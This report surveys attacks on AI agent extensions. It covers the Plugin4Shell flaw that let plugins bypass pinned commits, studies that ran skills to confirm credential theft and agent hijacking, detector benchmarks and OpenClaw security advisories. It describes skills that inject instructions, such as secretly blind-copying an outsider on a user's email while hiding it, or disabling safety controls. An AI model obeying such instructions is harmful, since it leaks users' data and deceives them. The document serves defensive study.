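Suppose a skill's files include a web address. The reviewer reads both the files and the page at that address, but the marketplace stores only a hash of the files. If the page's owner later replaces the page, the agent's behaviour will depend on the files and the new page, but the hash check will still pass because the files have not changed. The check would detect a switch to a different address, but not a change to the page itself. The same problem arises with a package listed without a version, because the files contain only the package's name.

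To detect the change, the marketplace would also have to store H(P₀), and the agent would have to compare it with the hash of the page it receives before the model reads any of the page. This works for a plain text file that rarely changes. But many web pages differ slightly on every visit, for instance because they show the date, so the check fails even when the instructions are the same. If the page sends the agent to another page or a script, that needs a hash too.

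A simpler solution is to copy the documentation into the skill's folder, where the ordinary hash covers it. The copy will go out of date, which is the problem the live link was meant to solve. That may hardly matter for a mature tool, but with new software like Stitch's, the author would have to publish a new version of the skill whenever the instructions changed, and someone would have to review each version.

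### Plugin4Shell

Several coding agents already had a way to keep an extension's content from changing. A plugin marketplace can pin each plugin (in the newer sense of a package of skills and other add-ons) to one commit, a saved snapshot of a Git repository identified by a 40-character hash. If the marketplace pins a reviewed commit, the agent should install only the reviewed files.

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not enforce pinned commits. Each agent requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked what it received. Git accepts names as well as hashes, and a name can look exactly like a hash. When both matched, Git used the name. The owner of a plugin's repository controls its names and could therefore make the agent install different code while it still reported the pinned commit. Gemini CLI's flaw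 involved a different name but had the same result.

The agents had the right hash but used it only for lookup. A hash is useful for security because anyone with the files can recalculate it, but the agents did not do so. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fix is one line of code that checks the received files and stops the installation if they do not match the pinned hash.

An attacker would first need control of the plugin's repository, by writing the plugin, stealing the maintainer's account or taking over an abandoned project. AIR reports elsewhere that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents, though these figures, like the earlier ones, come only from the company. Once the attacker has control, the victim might not have to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent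 Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), so the malicious code could replace a plugin that the user installed long before.

AIR notified all four vendors in June. On 27 September, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account of the vendors' responses with the vendors' own pages.

| Agent | First fixed version | Vendor's response, according to AIR | What the vendor's pages showed |
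|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June | A release dated 16 June, with no mention of the flaw |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI fixed it, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August | A listed change that verifies plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No fix by the time of disclosure | No listed change that verifies the commit |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix a product it was retiring | Google moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

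Outsiders can confirm the Codex fix from OpenAI's public changelog, but for Claude Code they have only AIR's report of what Anthropic told it. Digital Matters found that GitHub's documentation described pinned Copilot plugins as immune to this kind of change.

The flaw had no CVE number on 18 September, and none of the vendors had published an advisory. Digital Matters still found neither later that month. Many companies follow CVE records to decide what to update, and others read release notes. Neither method would have alerted a Claude Code user to this fix.

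The "millions of agents" in AIR's headline is an estimate of how many people use the four products, not how many attackers reached. AIR says a marketplace can block the main form of the attack by accepting only plugins from hosts that refuse names shaped like hashes, which in practice means GitHub. If so, plugins hosted on GitHub were already safe from that form, and only plugins hosted elsewhere exposed users of Claude Code, Codex and Copilot to it. Hosting on GitHub doesn't prevent the Gemini CLI variant, and the agents officially support other hosts. Still, most extensions in the large marketplaces come from GitHub, so the number of people at risk may have been much smaller than the headline suggests.

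AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in AI agents. That claim depends on a narrow definition, since attackers had already been distributing malicious extensions for a year. The flaw matters mainly because it left people vulnerable even when they had followed the usual advice to review and pin the plugin. They had no way to see that the agent ignored the pin.

### Which remedies would have worked

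| Remedy | Unpinned package | Changed web page | Plugin4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Works if it covers indirect dependencies | Does not apply to an ordinary page | Was already in use and failed |
| Verified hash of the extension's own files | Fails, because the files stay the same | Fails, because the files stay the same | Works |
| Verified hashes of outside content too | Works | Works, but any edit to the page sets off the check | Adds nothing |
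| Approval tied to content | Works only if it covers the package | Works only if it covers the page | Works if the agent hashes the files it installed |
| Limits on fetched instructions | Little help, because the package is code | Works | Little help, because the new files arrive as part of the plugin |

An agent can tie approval to content by storing a hash of what the user approved and asking again if the content changes. At present, approval usually remains valid after later edits. Asking again would have interrupted the silent updates in Plugin4Shell, though users might still have approved them, since few testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. Repeat requests are likely to work better in a company where a designated reviewer handles them. Showing only the changes would also help, because a reviewer is more likely to read twenty new lines than to reread five hundred.

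An agent can limit the risk from fetched instructions by refusing to open addresses that are not on an approved list, or by treating a fetched page as information and asking the user before installing anything it recommends. The second is a standard defence against indirect prompt injection. Either could have stopped AIR's script, but the list works only if someone other than the skill's author writes it, since AIR would have included its own address. The strictest limit is to remove network access. Skills that run through Anthropic's API already have none, so their code could not have downloaded the script. Anthropic's documentation also warns about the risk of skills that fetch outside pages, according to The Hacker News.

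SafeDep also recommends cutting off network access, along with pinned versions, manual review, a sandbox and scanning. The scanning tools it suggests include its own. A scanner can flag an unpinned package or an external link before anything goes wrong, but it cannot predict what the package or page will contain next month. The finding is therefore of little use unless someone pins the package or restricts access to the link.

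All of these remedies slow updates, and some updates fix security flaws. Freezing every version would preserve any known vulnerabilities in the packages a skill relies on. One compromise is to keep versions fixed but review newer ones regularly. Another is to wait two weeks before accepting a new release, which would have kept out postmark-mcp. Waiting works well for popular packages, where other people are likely to notice an attack first. It would do less against the attacker SafeDep describes, whose package might be used only by people who installed the malicious skill.

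For Plugin4Shell, Trent recommends turning off automatic plugin updates where an agent does not verify them properly. But the agent itself had to be updated to get the missing check, so a company that turned off updates for both would have kept the flaw. Copilot users had no fix to install in September, and Digital Matters suggested that they control who can add plugin sources and find out which repositories the pins refer to.

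Remote MCP servers are harder to pin to a reviewed version, because their code runs on the publisher's machine and the user has no files to hash. The client can store a hash of each tool's description and warn the user when it changes, much as Invariant Labs proposed. This would catch new instructions to the model in a description, but not a server that keeps its descriptions and changes what it does with the data it receives.

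## Malicious skills confirmed by running them

A scanner predicts a skill's behavior by examining its files. Researchers can test the prediction by running the skill on an isolated machine and recording which files it opens and where it sends data. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested thousands of suspicious skills this way and confirmed 157 as malicious.

### From suspicion to proof

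The team collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, the two marketplaces behind the earlier survey of fourteen patterns. It narrowed them down in three steps:

1. Text rules searched the instructions and scripts for a revised list of fourteen patterns, and a language model looked for manipulative wording in SKILL.md. This left 4,287 skills.
2. The team ran each of these several times in an isolated container stocked with fake login keys and access keys, while other programs recorded network traffic and file access. In 762 cases the skill gave at least one warning sign. It sent out a fake credential, contacted an undocumented address, decoded and ran disguised code, or unexpectedly used administrator rights.
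3. Two researchers read the logs and code for all 762 and compared what each skill had done with its documentation. They confirmed a skill only if both of them thought malice at least probable.

The fake keys make a leak traceable, as in Chen and colleagues' study of leaked credentials. If one appears in outgoing traffic, the researchers know that the skill took it and where it went, and no real key has been exposed.

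Even this does not prove theft, because a skill that posts to GitHub has to send GitHub a token and would send a planted one too. Someone has to judge whether the destination fits the skill's stated job. The reviewers rejected 605 of the 762 skills, mostly ordinary tools such as credential managers and security testing programs, so the automated warning signs were right only about one time in five.

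The paper's headline precision of 99.6% comes from an easier test that left out the ambiguous skills, which made up most of the 762. The team took 150 malicious skills from the 157 it had already confirmed and 150 benign ones from those that had matched no rule. The figure is also inconsistent with the paper's reported average of 0.6 false alarms in each of five rounds. That makes three in total, so precision cannot have exceeded 150/153, or 98.0%. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the study's published detection method on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills. Its precision averaged 66.3% and its recall 36.1%, although some of the malicious skills came from the study itself.

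The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Liu, Chen and colleagues treat the removals as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious, but a marketplace has little reason to defend an unknown author against a report of malware.

### What a test run can miss

Each run stopped after 60 seconds, so an attack that waits for a certain date or a certain kind of computer could go unnoticed. To estimate how many attacks they had missed, the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed. They judged that 1.9% were real attacks that needed more than one session to work. At that rate, the collection would contain about 78 more malicious skills, raising the malicious share from 0.16% to 0.24%.

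Another 93.2% of the 413 contained triggers that the test had not set off. The paper's appendix calls these skills "dormant malware", but a trigger in the code is not evidence of malice, and the researchers' own standard requires observed harmful behaviour. If all of these skills were malicious, about 4% of the collection would be malicious, some 26 times the published figure. The 157 is best read as a minimum, and the study gives no reliable maximum.

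The study probably undercounts attacks that use text to make an agent give its user biased advice. All four warning signs concern credentials, programs and network traffic, and these attacks may not produce any of them.

Running skills helps automatic detection. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, gave one language model different amounts of evidence about 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. They measured its performance with F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.70 with only the skill's contents, 0.85 when a record of a test run was added, and 0.89 when findings from text rules were added too. The full system, which used all three, caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills (85%) and raised five false alarms. Cisco's Skill Scanner, used with a language model, also caught 85% but raised 40 false alarms, although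 differences between the two systems' models may explain part of the gap.

In these test runs, the agent skipped dangerous steps, such as running an unknown download, and recorded what it had skipped and why. Much of the evidence therefore concerned harm that a skill requested but the agent did not carry out. Truong-Le and colleagues also warn that one run without malicious behaviour does not show that a skill is benign.

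### Why 0.16% and 26.1% can both be right

The earlier survey flagged 26.1% of skills as vulnerable, about 160 times the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious. The table shows how the share falls as the standard gets stricter.

| What the researchers counted | Collection | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with any of the original fourteen patterns | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | 26.1% |
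| Skills with a pattern rated High | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | 5.2% |
| Skills with a pattern from the revised list | 98,380 skills, January 2026 | 4.4% |
| Skills that gave a warning sign when run | 98,380 skills, January 2026 | 0.77% |
| Skills that two people confirmed as malicious | 98,380 skills, January 2026 | 0.16% |

The 26.1% of skills with a weakness include some that are only careless, such as those with unpinned dependencies. The 0.16% confirmed as malicious are limited to skills that did something harmful, apparently on purpose. If both rates applied to the same 100,000 skills, about 26,100 would have a weakness and 160 would be confirmed as malicious, so at most one in 163 of the skills with a weakness would be confirmed as malicious.

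The gap between the two figures includes many ambiguous skills. Koc and colleagues point out that the status of these skills depends on who wrote them, what the author disclosed and how much authority the agent has. A marketplace could use the higher figure to estimate how many authors need advice. The lower figure is a better starting point for estimating the chance that a listing is malware, though it is a minimum.

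### Credential thieves and agent hijackers

Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled 632 weaknesses in the 157 malicious skills, an average of 4.03 each. They found every one of the 14 techniques on their list except network scanning. The most common were downloading and running outside code (159 cases), manipulating the agent's behaviour (119), collecting credentials (112) and sending data to an outside address (86).

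Of the 632 weaknesses, 532 were in SKILL.md. These include both prompt injections and other weaknesses, such as download commands in the setup instructions. Only 209 fall under the four patterns that concern manipulating the agent. A code analyser that ignored SKILL.md would miss most weaknesses of both kinds.

The researchers also found that 115 of the skills did something their documentation did not mention, most often contacting an undisclosed address. They recommend comparing documentation with behaviour as the most effective single test. However, they do not report how often harmless skills have undocumented behaviour, which a marketplace would need to know before relying on this test.

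They divide the malicious skills into two types. "Data thieves" download and run outside code but do not tell the agent to override its other instructions. "Agent hijackers" do the reverse. They counted 110 thieves and 16 hijackers, plus eight skills that did both and 23 that did neither. One hijacker was an email skill that told the agent to blind-copy an outsider on every message and hide this from the user. The result was much like the theft by postmark-mcp, but the skill used a text instruction instead of an added line of code.

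The two techniques are negatively correlated. Of the 118 skills that fetched outside code, 6.8% also contained an override, compared with 41.0% of the other 39. The researchers conclude that attackers follow two distinct strategies and that a single detection system will miss one of them.

One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills (54.1%). All 85 were based on one template, and each imitated a different brand. The publisher assured users that their credentials would never leave the computer, but the skills installed code from the attacker's server. At least 83 of the 85 fetched outside code.

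Suppose all 85 skills fetched code and none contained an override, which is plausible because they share a template. Without them, 24% of the skills that fetched code would contain an override, compared with 41% of the others. With only 72 skills left, chance could easily explain that difference. Both kinds of attack exist, but the evidence that attackers avoid combining them comes largely from one attacker's 85 skills.

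The evidence for the reported link between collecting credentials and sending data out is also weak. The researchers compared 91 pairs of techniques, and with that many comparisons, some pairs will appear linked by chance. The correction they chose therefore requires a p-value below about 0.0005. They say this link meets that threshold, but its p-value is 0.020.

Some of the 157 skills may be tests that researchers left online rather than the work of criminals. One is a copy of a PowerPoint skill with three added lines, which run a "backup" script that uploads the user's file. Schmotz and colleagues had published almost the same change as a demonstration in October 2025. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar skill whose upload address contains the name of SkillJect, an academic project on attacking skills. Running such a skill shows that it takes the file, but not why its author published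 it.

### MalSkillBench and its three dimensions

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, built a large collection of malicious skills for testing detectors. They classify each skill in three ways:

- **Vector:** whether the attack is in code, in text (prompt injection) or split between the two.
- **Behaviour:** what the attack does. Nine of the 15 behaviours, such as credential theft and ransomware, are familiar from other malware. The other six target the agent itself, for instance by replacing its goals.
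- **Placement:** where in the skill the attack sits, such as in a new script or in a few sentences of the instructions.

Text can carry all 15 behaviours, but code and mixed attacks can carry only the nine familiar ones. Code has four possible placements, while text and mixed attacks have three each, which gives 9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 108 combinations. A hidden instruction to send away the user's conversation matches two of the fourteen patterns, but it has a single position in MalSkillBench because vector (text), behaviour (data exfiltration) and placement (concealment) are separate dimensions.

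The benchmark contains 3,944 malicious skills. The researchers made 3,214 of them, found 703 on ClawHub and took 27 from the test files of existing scanners. They confirmed the 703 by reading them, although they call the benchmark "runtime-verified". They counted their own prompt injections as verified if the agent either obeyed the injection or recognised and refused it, so a verified attack did not necessarily work.

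The 703 skills from ClawHub are very similar. In 607 of them (86.3%), the instructions told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, the trick used in ClawHavoc. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 (81%). Only 12 skills targeted the agent itself. One of these changed the agent's settings so that every later session would fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

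The researchers write that prompt injection is nearly absent from the 703 skills. But elsewhere in the paper, their example of prompt injection is a fake prerequisite, because its text persuades an agent to install malware. By that definition, prompt injection would be the most common attack in the sample.

### How the detectors fared

Guo and colleagues tested twelve detectors, counting rules-only and model-assisted versions of the same tool separately. They also ran the detectors on 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that they presumed benign. The table gives recall for four of the detectors, with false alarms in the last column.

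| Detector | All malicious skills | Code injection | Prompt injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a model | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | 92.7% | 96.5% | 83.1% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 99.2% | 74.8% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 46.9% | 18.7% | 384 |

In the paper's detailed results, Sentry's scanner reached 98.4% recall on the whole benchmark and was almost as good on prompt injection as on code. Other tools dropped sharply on prompt injection, such as AI-Infra-Guard, which fell by 24 points. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which gives 98.4% as the best tool's recall on code injection and says that the tool "collapses" on prompt injection.

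The model-assisted Cisco scanner and AI-Infra-Guard performed worst on text that distorts an agent's answers, catching 32.1% and 35.8% of cases, respectively. Harmless skills also tell an agent how to answer, so a detector must determine whether the instruction serves the user's task.

Sentry had high recall, but it also flagged 23% of the benign skills as malicious. In a marketplace where 0.16% of skills are malicious, it would raise about 150 false alarms for every malicious skill it caught. The false-alarm rate might be lower on less popular skills, which may do fewer things that look suspicious.

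VirusTotal's results depended most on the sample. Its recall was 21.6% on the full benchmark but 87.9% on the 703 skills from ClawHub. The full benchmark includes those 703, and VirusTotal caught only about 7% of the other malicious skills. Most of the ClawHub skills delivered malware, and VirusTotal recognised 99.3% of these, but it recognised only three of the 33 that stole credentials directly. Some of its malware detections may also have relied on the same public reports that led the researchers to the malware.

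Guo and colleagues conclude that testing only on real cases is misleading. That is a fair warning about new attacks, but the full benchmark has its own bias. The researchers built it to cover the 108 combinations roughly evenly, and no known marketplace has such a mix. The 87.9% figure is more relevant to a user worried about another ClawHavoc, while the 7% figure is more relevant to one worried about attackers changing their methods.

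### Hidden attacks sorted by goal

Language models give some words more weight than others when processing text, a mechanism called attention. The tool Attention Tracker uses attention to find instructions injected into documents. It does not work on skills, which consist of instructions throughout. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it flagged all 4,000 benign skills.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) uses the same signal only to choose which passages to examine closely. A small model processes the whole skill, and a larger one judges the five passages that received the most attention. Checking 134,934 skills from Lobehub, ClawHub and skills.sh this way cost an estimated $34.

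The researchers never ran the skills. Two of them read 359 skills that the system or a comparison method had flagged, and classed 131 as malicious, 80 as security-testing tools and 27 as false alarms. They could not agree on the other 121. Their reported precision of 83% leaves out the security tools and the disputed skills. Counting the disputed skills as false alarms would lower precision to 47%, and counting them all as malicious would raise it to 90%. Test runs might have settled some of these disputes, but not those about what a skill's author intended.

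Of the 131 malicious skills, 49 made little effort to hide their purpose, and some had words like "stealer" in their titles. The other 82 posed as ordinary tools. The researchers classified each of these by its main goal.

| Main goal | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials and other secrets | 35 | 43% |
| Installing malware | 34 | 41% |
| Disabling safety controls | 4 | 5% |
| Spying on conversations | 4 | 5% |
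| Giving an attacker remote control | 3 | 4% |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 2% |

Attackers may have used text more often than the low figure for prompt injection suggests, because the study classifies skills by their goal. It concentrates on the instructions in SKILL.md and largely excludes malicious scripts. It counts an instruction that makes an agent upload a password file as credential theft, though Guo and colleagues could count the same skill as prompt injection because it works through text. The two largest groups also overlap, since malware often steals credentials once a user has installed it, as it did in ClawHavoc.

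### How a few campaigns shape the categories

Zhao and colleagues found that two publishers accounted for most of the malicious skills they confirmed. They analysed 66,157 skills from an April 2026 copy of ClawHub, ran the 2,473 that looked suspicious and reviewed the results by hand. They confirmed 627 as malicious, of which 354 came from hightower6eu, the main ClawHavoc account, and 198 from one other publisher.

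The next table compares the three studies that searched whole collections. For Etteib and colleagues' collection, the table lists a group of skills that shared an attacker's server as the largest source, because the paper does not break its results down by publisher.

| Collection | Malicious skills | From the largest sources | Malicious share | Share without those sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
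| skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 157 | 85 from one publisher | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| ClawHub | 627 | 552 from two publishers | 0.95% | 0.11% |
| Lobehub, ClawHub and skills.sh | 131 | 5 from one group | 0.10% | 0.09% |

The overall shares differ by a factor of almost ten, but without the largest sources they are all close to one in 1,000. Part of that agreement may be luck, since the studies used different methods and all of them probably missed some cases. Still, whether a collection included a large campaign seems to matter more than which marketplace it came from. Timing can matter just as much, since Zhao and colleagues could identify only 23 of their 627 malicious skills in ClawHub's records when they checked again in July.

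The same concentration distorts the attack categories. If one attacker uploads a template hundreds of times, a table of attack types counts their method hundreds of times. A taxonomy based only on the 703 ClawHub skills would make fake prerequisites prominent and might make attacks on the agent's goals a minor category.

How researchers look for cases can add to this. Guo and colleagues started with skills named in public reports, then searched for others by the same accounts. This is a sensible way to find malware, but it favours campaigns that somebody has already noticed and accounts that publish a lot. Liu, Chen and colleagues searched more widely, but they ran a skill in a container only if it matched one of their fourteen patterns. Their 13 techniques therefore show which parts of an existing list occur in practice, and their search could easily have missed a new kind of attack.

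Combining datasets helps less than one might expect. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 13 public sources. Removing duplicates reduced its malicious records from 8,414 to 7,539, and MalSkillBench's own skills from 3,944 to 3,430. In 34 cases, a skill was labelled malicious in one record and benign in another. A single source supplied 2,755 of the 3,320 skills in the largest attack category, so the combined dataset still reflects the choices of a few research teams.

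Wang and colleagues also trained simple text classifiers on some of the skills and tested them on others. The best one had an average F1 of 0.932 when the training and test skills came from the same mix of sources, but only 0.665 on sources it had not seen. It caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from the new sources but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. It had apparently learned what benign skills look like in particular datasets and classified unfamiliar ones as malicious.

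Results for a single scanner can vary even more, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing the sample and settings. NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught none of the malicious skills in Wang and colleagues' test on unseen sources, where it ran without a language model and scanned only the main instructions. It caught 20% in a test by Etteib and colleagues and an average of 88% in Zhao and colleagues' test, which used five different models.

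One well-documented case is enough to justify a category in a taxonomy, so the 12 ClawHub skills that targeted the agent justify categories for such attacks. Estimating how common each category is requires a more representative sample, and researchers can get closer to one by counting campaigns as well as skills. In a count of campaigns, the brand-imitation template would be one case in Liu, Chen and colleagues' results instead of 85.

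## OpenClaw's security reports mapped to known software weaknesses

OpenClaw, the agent whose users ClawHavoc targeted, also had hundreds of reported flaws in its own code. It runs on the user's machine and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack. It can read and write files, run commands, control a web browser and install skills from ClawHub. It launched in November 2025 as Clawdbot and became OpenClaw in January 2026. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that it had more than 250,000 GitHub stars within four months of its launch.

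OpenClaw's code, bug reports and many of its fixes are public, so researchers can trace a reported flaw to the code that caused it. With a closed product, outsiders see mostly what the vendor chooses to publish. But OpenClaw's fame and openness also attract people looking for flaws, so the 470 advisories filed against it in eleven weeks do not show that it was less secure than agents whose flaws nobody publishes.

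### From complaints to CWE labels

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, translated users' and developers' reports about OpenClaw into entries from MITRE's CWE catalogue. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, dated January to July 2026, and had two language models look for security concerns. Both models picked out the same 1,218 posts.
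2. They read these posts and kept 162 that described a concrete concern. From 358 issues tagged as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository, they kept 180.
3. For each report, they identified the behaviour, what it affected and its apparent cause, and assigned a CWE entry only where the report contained evidence for it. Two people checked each item, and a third settled their differences.

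A single report could receive several labels. The paper's worked example assigns CWE-284 (improper access control) to a gateway open to anyone, CWE-521 to weak passwords and CWE-778 to a missing audit trail. The gateway is the control program that connects OpenClaw's other parts. A label means the report contains evidence of that type of weakness, not that anyone has confirmed an exploitable flaw.

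The 342 reports produced 521 labels of 59 types, which the researchers sorted into eight groups.

| Group | Labels | Share | Most frequent entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | CWE-284, improper access control |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | CWE-20, improper input validation |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | CWE-829, functionality from an untrusted source |
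| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | CWE-522, insufficiently protected credentials |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | CWE-918, server-side request forgery |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | CWE-693, protection mechanism failure |

Third-party skills, plugins and dependencies fall mainly under the execution group, so most of the labels concern OpenClaw itself or how people set it up. None of the four categories used for extensions matches the resources or monitoring groups. For example, one user's agent got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours.

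Reddit supplied fewer than half of the reports but 63% of the labels, because the average post received two labels and the average GitHub issue only about one. The percentages therefore depend heavily on Reddit posts, which often describe a symptom without its cause. One user complained that OpenClaw had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission, which the paper presents as an access problem. The cause could have been a permissive setting, an injected instruction or a misinterpreted request. The researchers used broader CWE entries when a post lacked detail, which is sensible but makes the largest group hard to interpret.

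The 6.7% for secrets also understates how often credentials were at risk, because many reports in the exposure group concern leaked keys and passwords too. One post about a poorly protected installation received both CWE-200 and CWE-522.

### How reliable the labels are

The two annotators agreed on 95.1% of the Reddit posts and 97.2% of the GitHub issues, with kappas of 0.875 and 0.905. These figures probably measure agreement on a simple decision, such as whether a report belonged in the study, rather than on the choice of CWE entry. They imply that the annotators would have matched by chance on about 61% of the posts and 71% of the issues, far more often than two people choosing among dozens of entries would. It remains unclear how often two people would pick the same entry for the same report.

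To check whether the language models had missed relevant posts, the researchers also read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant. This suggests that few of the rejected posts were relevant, but the total missed could still be large, because a miss rate of up to about 1.5% could produce the same result. That rate would mean about 360 missed posts among the roughly 24,000 excluded, more than twice as many as the study kept. Akhond and colleagues therefore treat their counts as minimums and do not claim to measure how common each weakness is.

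### What AVID added

CWE-20 covers a product that fails to check its input properly, whether the input goes to a database or a language model. To show what was specific to AI, the researchers added a second scheme from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which classifies failures in AI systems. They matched each of their eight groups to the nearest AVID categories. Exposure matched information leaks and exfiltration. Injection matched bypassing a model, poisoning the material a system takes in, and ordinary software vulnerabilities.

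The AVID categories help explain why a familiar flaw can have unfamiliar effects in an agent. Unchecked text might corrupt a page if it is entered in a web form, but in an agent's context it might lead the model to send a file. The researchers matched whole groups to AVID, not individual reports, so the mapping can't be used to count how many of the 87 injection labels involved a model. The Reddit posts in that group emphasised prompt injection, but the GitHub issues more often concerned ordinary failures to check or clean input, so the 16.7% figure is not a rate of prompt injection.

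### Where 470 advisories clustered

Security advisories usually describe a specific flaw and its fix, so they are better evidence of causes than Reddit posts. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the component where each flaw occurred. The table compares the full set with the 190 the researchers had in February.

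| Component | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Filter that decides which commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools the model can call | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container that isolates the agent | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text in the model's context | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
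| Other | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |

Just over half of the advisories concern the gateway and the connections to messaging apps. The gateway had the most serious flaws, with seven rated Critical and 47 rated High. A flaw there matters more than its severity rating suggests, because the other components rely on the gateway to decide whom to trust.

Counting OpenClaw's advisories exaggerates the number of separate mistakes, much as counting skills exaggerates the number of separate attackers. OpenClaw has separate code for each of 15 messaging platforms, and the code for each must check whether the sender may give the agent orders. In 13 of the 35 messaging advisories known in February, the code identified senders by a display name or username, which the sender can change, instead of by their permanent account number. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented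 all 13.

The command filter had a similar problem. It checked the text of each command, but the computer could interpret that text differently than the filter did. In February, developers separately fixed three failures that all came from assuming the two interpretations would match.

The researchers conclude that OpenClaw's components each make their own trust decisions, with no common check across them. The messaging and command-filter cases support this well. However, the paper presents its analysis of causes as covering all 470 advisories, when most of its counts come from the February set. For many of the 280 later advisories, the only evidence is the component totals. Those totals also changed quickly, with the command filter falling from first in February to third by April, probably in part because security researchers had turned their attention elsewhere.

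The paper's examples from the 28 plugin and skill advisories are flaws in OpenClaw's own handling of extensions, such as one that let files escape their intended folder during plugin installation, so 28 is not a count of malicious extensions. The paper's main example of a malicious skill, a fake Yahoo Finance tool, was reported to the developers as an ordinary GitHub issue. The abstract says the skill's malware runs "entirely within the LLM context", but in the paper's fuller account, the user downloads and runs a program, as in ClawHavoc.

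Only 11 advisories concern text in the model's context. In one, OpenClaw copied information about a Slack channel into the system prompt, where a model could mistake it for an instruction. The number may be low partly because advisories are meant for flaws that developers can fix in code. Developers can stop copying that text into the prompt, but they can't fix a model's general tendency to follow hostile instructions by correcting a line of code.

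### From report to weakness class: CVE-2026-25253

Even a well-documented flaw can have more than one CWE label. *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in OpenClaw before version 2026.1.29. The Control UI, the web page where users manage the agent, took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, connected without the user's confirmation and sent the user's stored access token. A user who clicked a malicious link could therefore give the token to an attacker.

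According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the attacker could then change OpenClaw's settings and run code on the user's machine. This worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections, because the user's browser made the outgoing connection. The fix makes the page ask the user to confirm a new gateway address.

Getting from this report to a weakness class takes three decisions:

1. **Separate the weakness from its consequences.** The advisory's title emphasises running code remotely, but the attacker could do that only after getting the token. CWE classifies the underlying weakness.
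2. **Identify the cause.** The page trusted an address that anyone could put in a link, and connected to it automatically.
3. **Choose the entry.** MITRE chose CWE-669, incorrect resource transfer between spheres, where a "sphere" is an area under one party's control. GitHub's advisory uses CWE-668, exposure of a resource to the wrong sphere.

Both labels are defensible, since a secret passed from the user's control to an attacker's. But neither describes the unchecked address or the missing confirmation, which a developer would have to fix. In Akhond and colleagues' scheme, the flaw could plausibly go under access, exposure or secrets.

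Suwansathit and colleagues use the same abbreviated advisory number for a third weakness, server-side request forgery in the agent's tools. That label fits CVE-2026-25253 poorly, because the connection came from the user's browser, not a server. They seem to have given the number to a related flaw elsewhere in OpenClaw.

The attack stole a credential, as many malicious skills do, but it needed no extension and no mistake by the model. The fix also did not protect the token everywhere. GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026) describes a March advisory about OpenClaw's Mac app, which put the gateway's token and password in a web address. The Control UI then saved the token in the browser's storage, where scripts could read it.

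### The four extension categories beside CWE

CWE entries describe weaknesses in a product, but an incident with an extension involves at least two products, the extension and the agent that loads it. The same incident can therefore match one entry for the extension and another for the agent.

The table paraphrases MITRE's definitions. "Published" means a study or vulnerability database has applied the entry to a comparable case. "Inferred" means the match is based only on comparing the definition with the extension weakness.

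| Extension weakness | CWE entry | What the entry covers | Basis | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | CWE-1427 | Building prompts so that the model cannot distinguish user input from the developer's instructions | Published | Loose for fetched text, poor for a skill's own instructions |
| Data exfiltration: sensitive data sent out | CWE-201 | Sending data that includes sensitive information the recipient should not have | Inferred | Loose |
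| Data exfiltration: exposed credentials | CWE-522 | Storing or sending credentials insecurely | Published for agents, inferred for extensions | Close |
| Privilege escalation: excess privilege | CWE-250 | Performing an operation with more privilege than it needs | Inferred | Loose |
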